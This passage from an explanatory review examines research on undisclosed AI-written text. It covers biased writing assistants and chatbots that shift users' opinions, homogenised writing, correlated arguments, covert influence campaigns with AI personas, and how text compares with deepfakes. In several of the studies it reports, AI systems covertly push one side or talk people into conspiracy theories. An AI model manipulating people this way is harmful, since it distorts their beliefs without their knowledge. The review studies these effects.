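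None of these readers knew that AI had drafted the text, and Röttger and colleagues did not test a version that disclosed it. Concealment probably matters more here than for policy arguments. Clear, confident sentences are evidence of a person's education only if that person wrote them, so a reader who knew AI had drafted them would have good reason to ignore that evidence. A writer who does not disclose the AI may therefore gain trust from its prose, as well as avoid the disclosure penalty.

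### Writers' own opinions

A biased writing assistant can shift its user's opinion. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. These people argued more for that side in their posts and leaned towards it in a survey afterwards.

Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues later found similar shifts in two experiments with 2,582 people who saw biased autocomplete suggestions while writing about social issues. Most of them didn't notice the bias. Warning them about it, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect.

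Velez and colleagues found a comparable effect in conversations with a chatbot. Before their main experiment, they paid participants to discuss social media with it. People whose chatbot had instructions to be positive about social media ended up 0.17 standard deviations more favourable towards it than those whose chatbot gave both sides. Three weeks later, the difference was still 0.10 standard deviations.

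The users in these experiments knew they were dealing with software, but not that it favoured one side. An "AI-generated" label on the finished post would reach only the post's readers, and it wouldn't tell them about the bias. Revealing the bias would require companies to disclose how they had instructed the assistant, or outsiders to test it.

### A narrower range of expression

People who use the same few models may also start to sound alike. Readers in Röttger and colleagues' study rated AI-assisted paragraphs as more similar to one another than human ones on 22 of the 29 qualities, partly because the AI helped weak writers most. It raised confidence ratings by 18 points for writers whose own paragraphs had seemed unconfident, but by fewer than three for those who already seemed confident.

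Something similar happened with fiction in a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser. Readers thought short stories were better when the writers had got ideas from a language model, but those stories were also more alike than stories written without its ideas.

Similar wording does little harm to belief if the opinions and reasons are still the writers' own. The danger is greater when the model supplies the reasons too. Suppose that each of n opinions has the same correlation, ρ, with every other. Averaging them then gives only as much information as this number of independent opinions:

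n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.1, a hundred opinions are worth about nine independent ones, and a thousand are worth just under ten. The 0.1 is invented, and none of these experiments measured the correlation in a real public debate. Human opinions were never fully independent even before chatbots, because people shared newspapers and slogans.

Concealment makes this worse, because readers can't allow for a common source they don't know about. A councillor who receives a hundred letters against a car park, each with the same four arguments, may conclude that a hundred residents thought of them separately. If each letter carried an AI label, the councillor would at least suspect otherwise. But the label wouldn't show whether a resident had asked the AI for arguments or only for help with grammar.

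### Corrected beliefs and failed campaigns

AI's persuasive power can also make people better informed. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average, a larger effect than that of the openly persuasive conversation in their own study. If someone stops believing that the moon landings were staged after reading an accurate but unlabelled AI explanation, her belief about the landings has become more accurate, even if she is wrong about who wrote the explanation.

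AI can also use the same ability to persuade people to adopt conspiracy theories, as it did in an experiment cited by Hackenburg and colleagues in their 2026 paper. The benefit therefore depends on who instructs the AI. It also depends on what the AI text replaces, since much political advocacy by people is selective or misleading too.

Real influence campaigns have often achieved little. Jaidka and Ahmed mention reports of covert campaigns that used language models to write comments and create fake personas but attracted little engagement. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) studied an older campaign written by people, in which Russian influence accounts posted on Twitter before the 2016 US election. They found no meaningful link between seeing the posts and changes in Americans' attitudes or votes. One percent of users accounted for 70% of the exposure.

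Reaching people is often harder than persuading them. In one week of September 2026, only about 0.5% of American conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude concerned elections or voting, according to figures that Velez and colleagues quote. Noels and colleagues describe an estimate that chatbots persuade about as well per person as video advertisements made by people, but that getting voters to talk to a chatbot costs much more. People come across AI-written posts in their feeds, however, without having to start a conversation.

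This record is only partly reassuring, because investigators can study only the campaigns they have caught and may have missed successful ones. AI also reduces the cost of a campaign, even where it doesn't make it more persuasive. Noels and colleagues cite a study in which propaganda articles from GPT-3, a model from 2020, were nearly as effective as human-written ones. A campaign that once needed hundreds of writers could now manage with a few.

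### Text and images compared

No experiment has measured the harm from undisclosed AI text and from synthetic images on the same scale. The closest studies often measure different things.

| Aspect of the risk | Text | Images, audio and video | Common measure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity per item: belief in a false event | Barari and colleagues: 42% believed an invented scandal | Barari and colleagues: 42% believed it as a deepfake video | Yes, but a person wrote the text |
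| Severity per item: attitudes | Hackenburg and colleagues: one AI-written message moved policy support by about 7 points | Barari and colleagues, in an earlier version: the deepfake lowered feelings towards a senator by about 4.5 points | No |
| Number of people exposed | Russell and colleagues: AI wrote all or part of about 9% of newspaper articles | California Senate committee: one AI video app had a million downloads in five days | No, and neither figure counts readers or viewers |
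| Chance that people detect it | Joos and colleagues: 49% correct on AI-altered posts | Xue and colleagues: 62.5% correct on silent video clips | Partly, as the tasks differed |
| Chance that platforms detect it | Pursuit: Reddit removed 21 of 34 covert accounts | Rijsbosch and colleagues: platforms labelled 33% of high-risk deepfakes | No |
| Ease of correction | Gallegos and colleagues: an AI label barely changed the effect of policy messages | Clark and Lewandowsky: a specific warning removed over 60% of a deepfake's effect | No |

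The evidence on severity gives little reason to think a false story is harmless because it has no pictures, but it doesn't show that text is worse than images. A seven-point change in support for a policy isn't necessarily harmful, since the arguments may be good. But a senator who loses support over a scandal that never happened has clearly been wronged. Other experiments found that deepfakes damaged reputations more than text did.

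The entries on correction are the least comparable. Gallegos and colleagues had removed the errors from their messages, so the label had nothing false to correct. In practice, a fake photograph can be easier to correct than text because a single fact can discredit it, such as proof that the minister it shows was abroad that day. An article that misleads by selecting facts may contain no sentence that anyone can refute, and if there are many different posts, each would need its own correction.

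The biggest gap in the evidence is how many people see each kind of content. If a fake video did ten times as much harm per viewer as an AI-written post, but such posts reached twenty times as many people, the posts would do twice as much harm in total. These numbers are invented, and the experiments provide no real ones. Röttger and colleagues note that people now make tens of billions of requests for AI writing help each month, but many of the results are harmless or are private, such as emails. A few videos can also reach a very large audience.

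It is unproven whether undisclosed AI text is a greater or smaller risk than synthetic images. But text seems at least as hard for people to detect, and in some experiments it convinced them of a false story about as well as a video did, so images are not the only concern.

Labels would also correct different mistakes in images and text. A label on a fake photograph corrects the belief that a camera recorded the scene, while a label on AI-written text is most useful where readers are wrong about who is speaking or how many people agree. Readers on r/ChangeMyView were wrong in this way, and the councillor reading the letters about the car park would be too.
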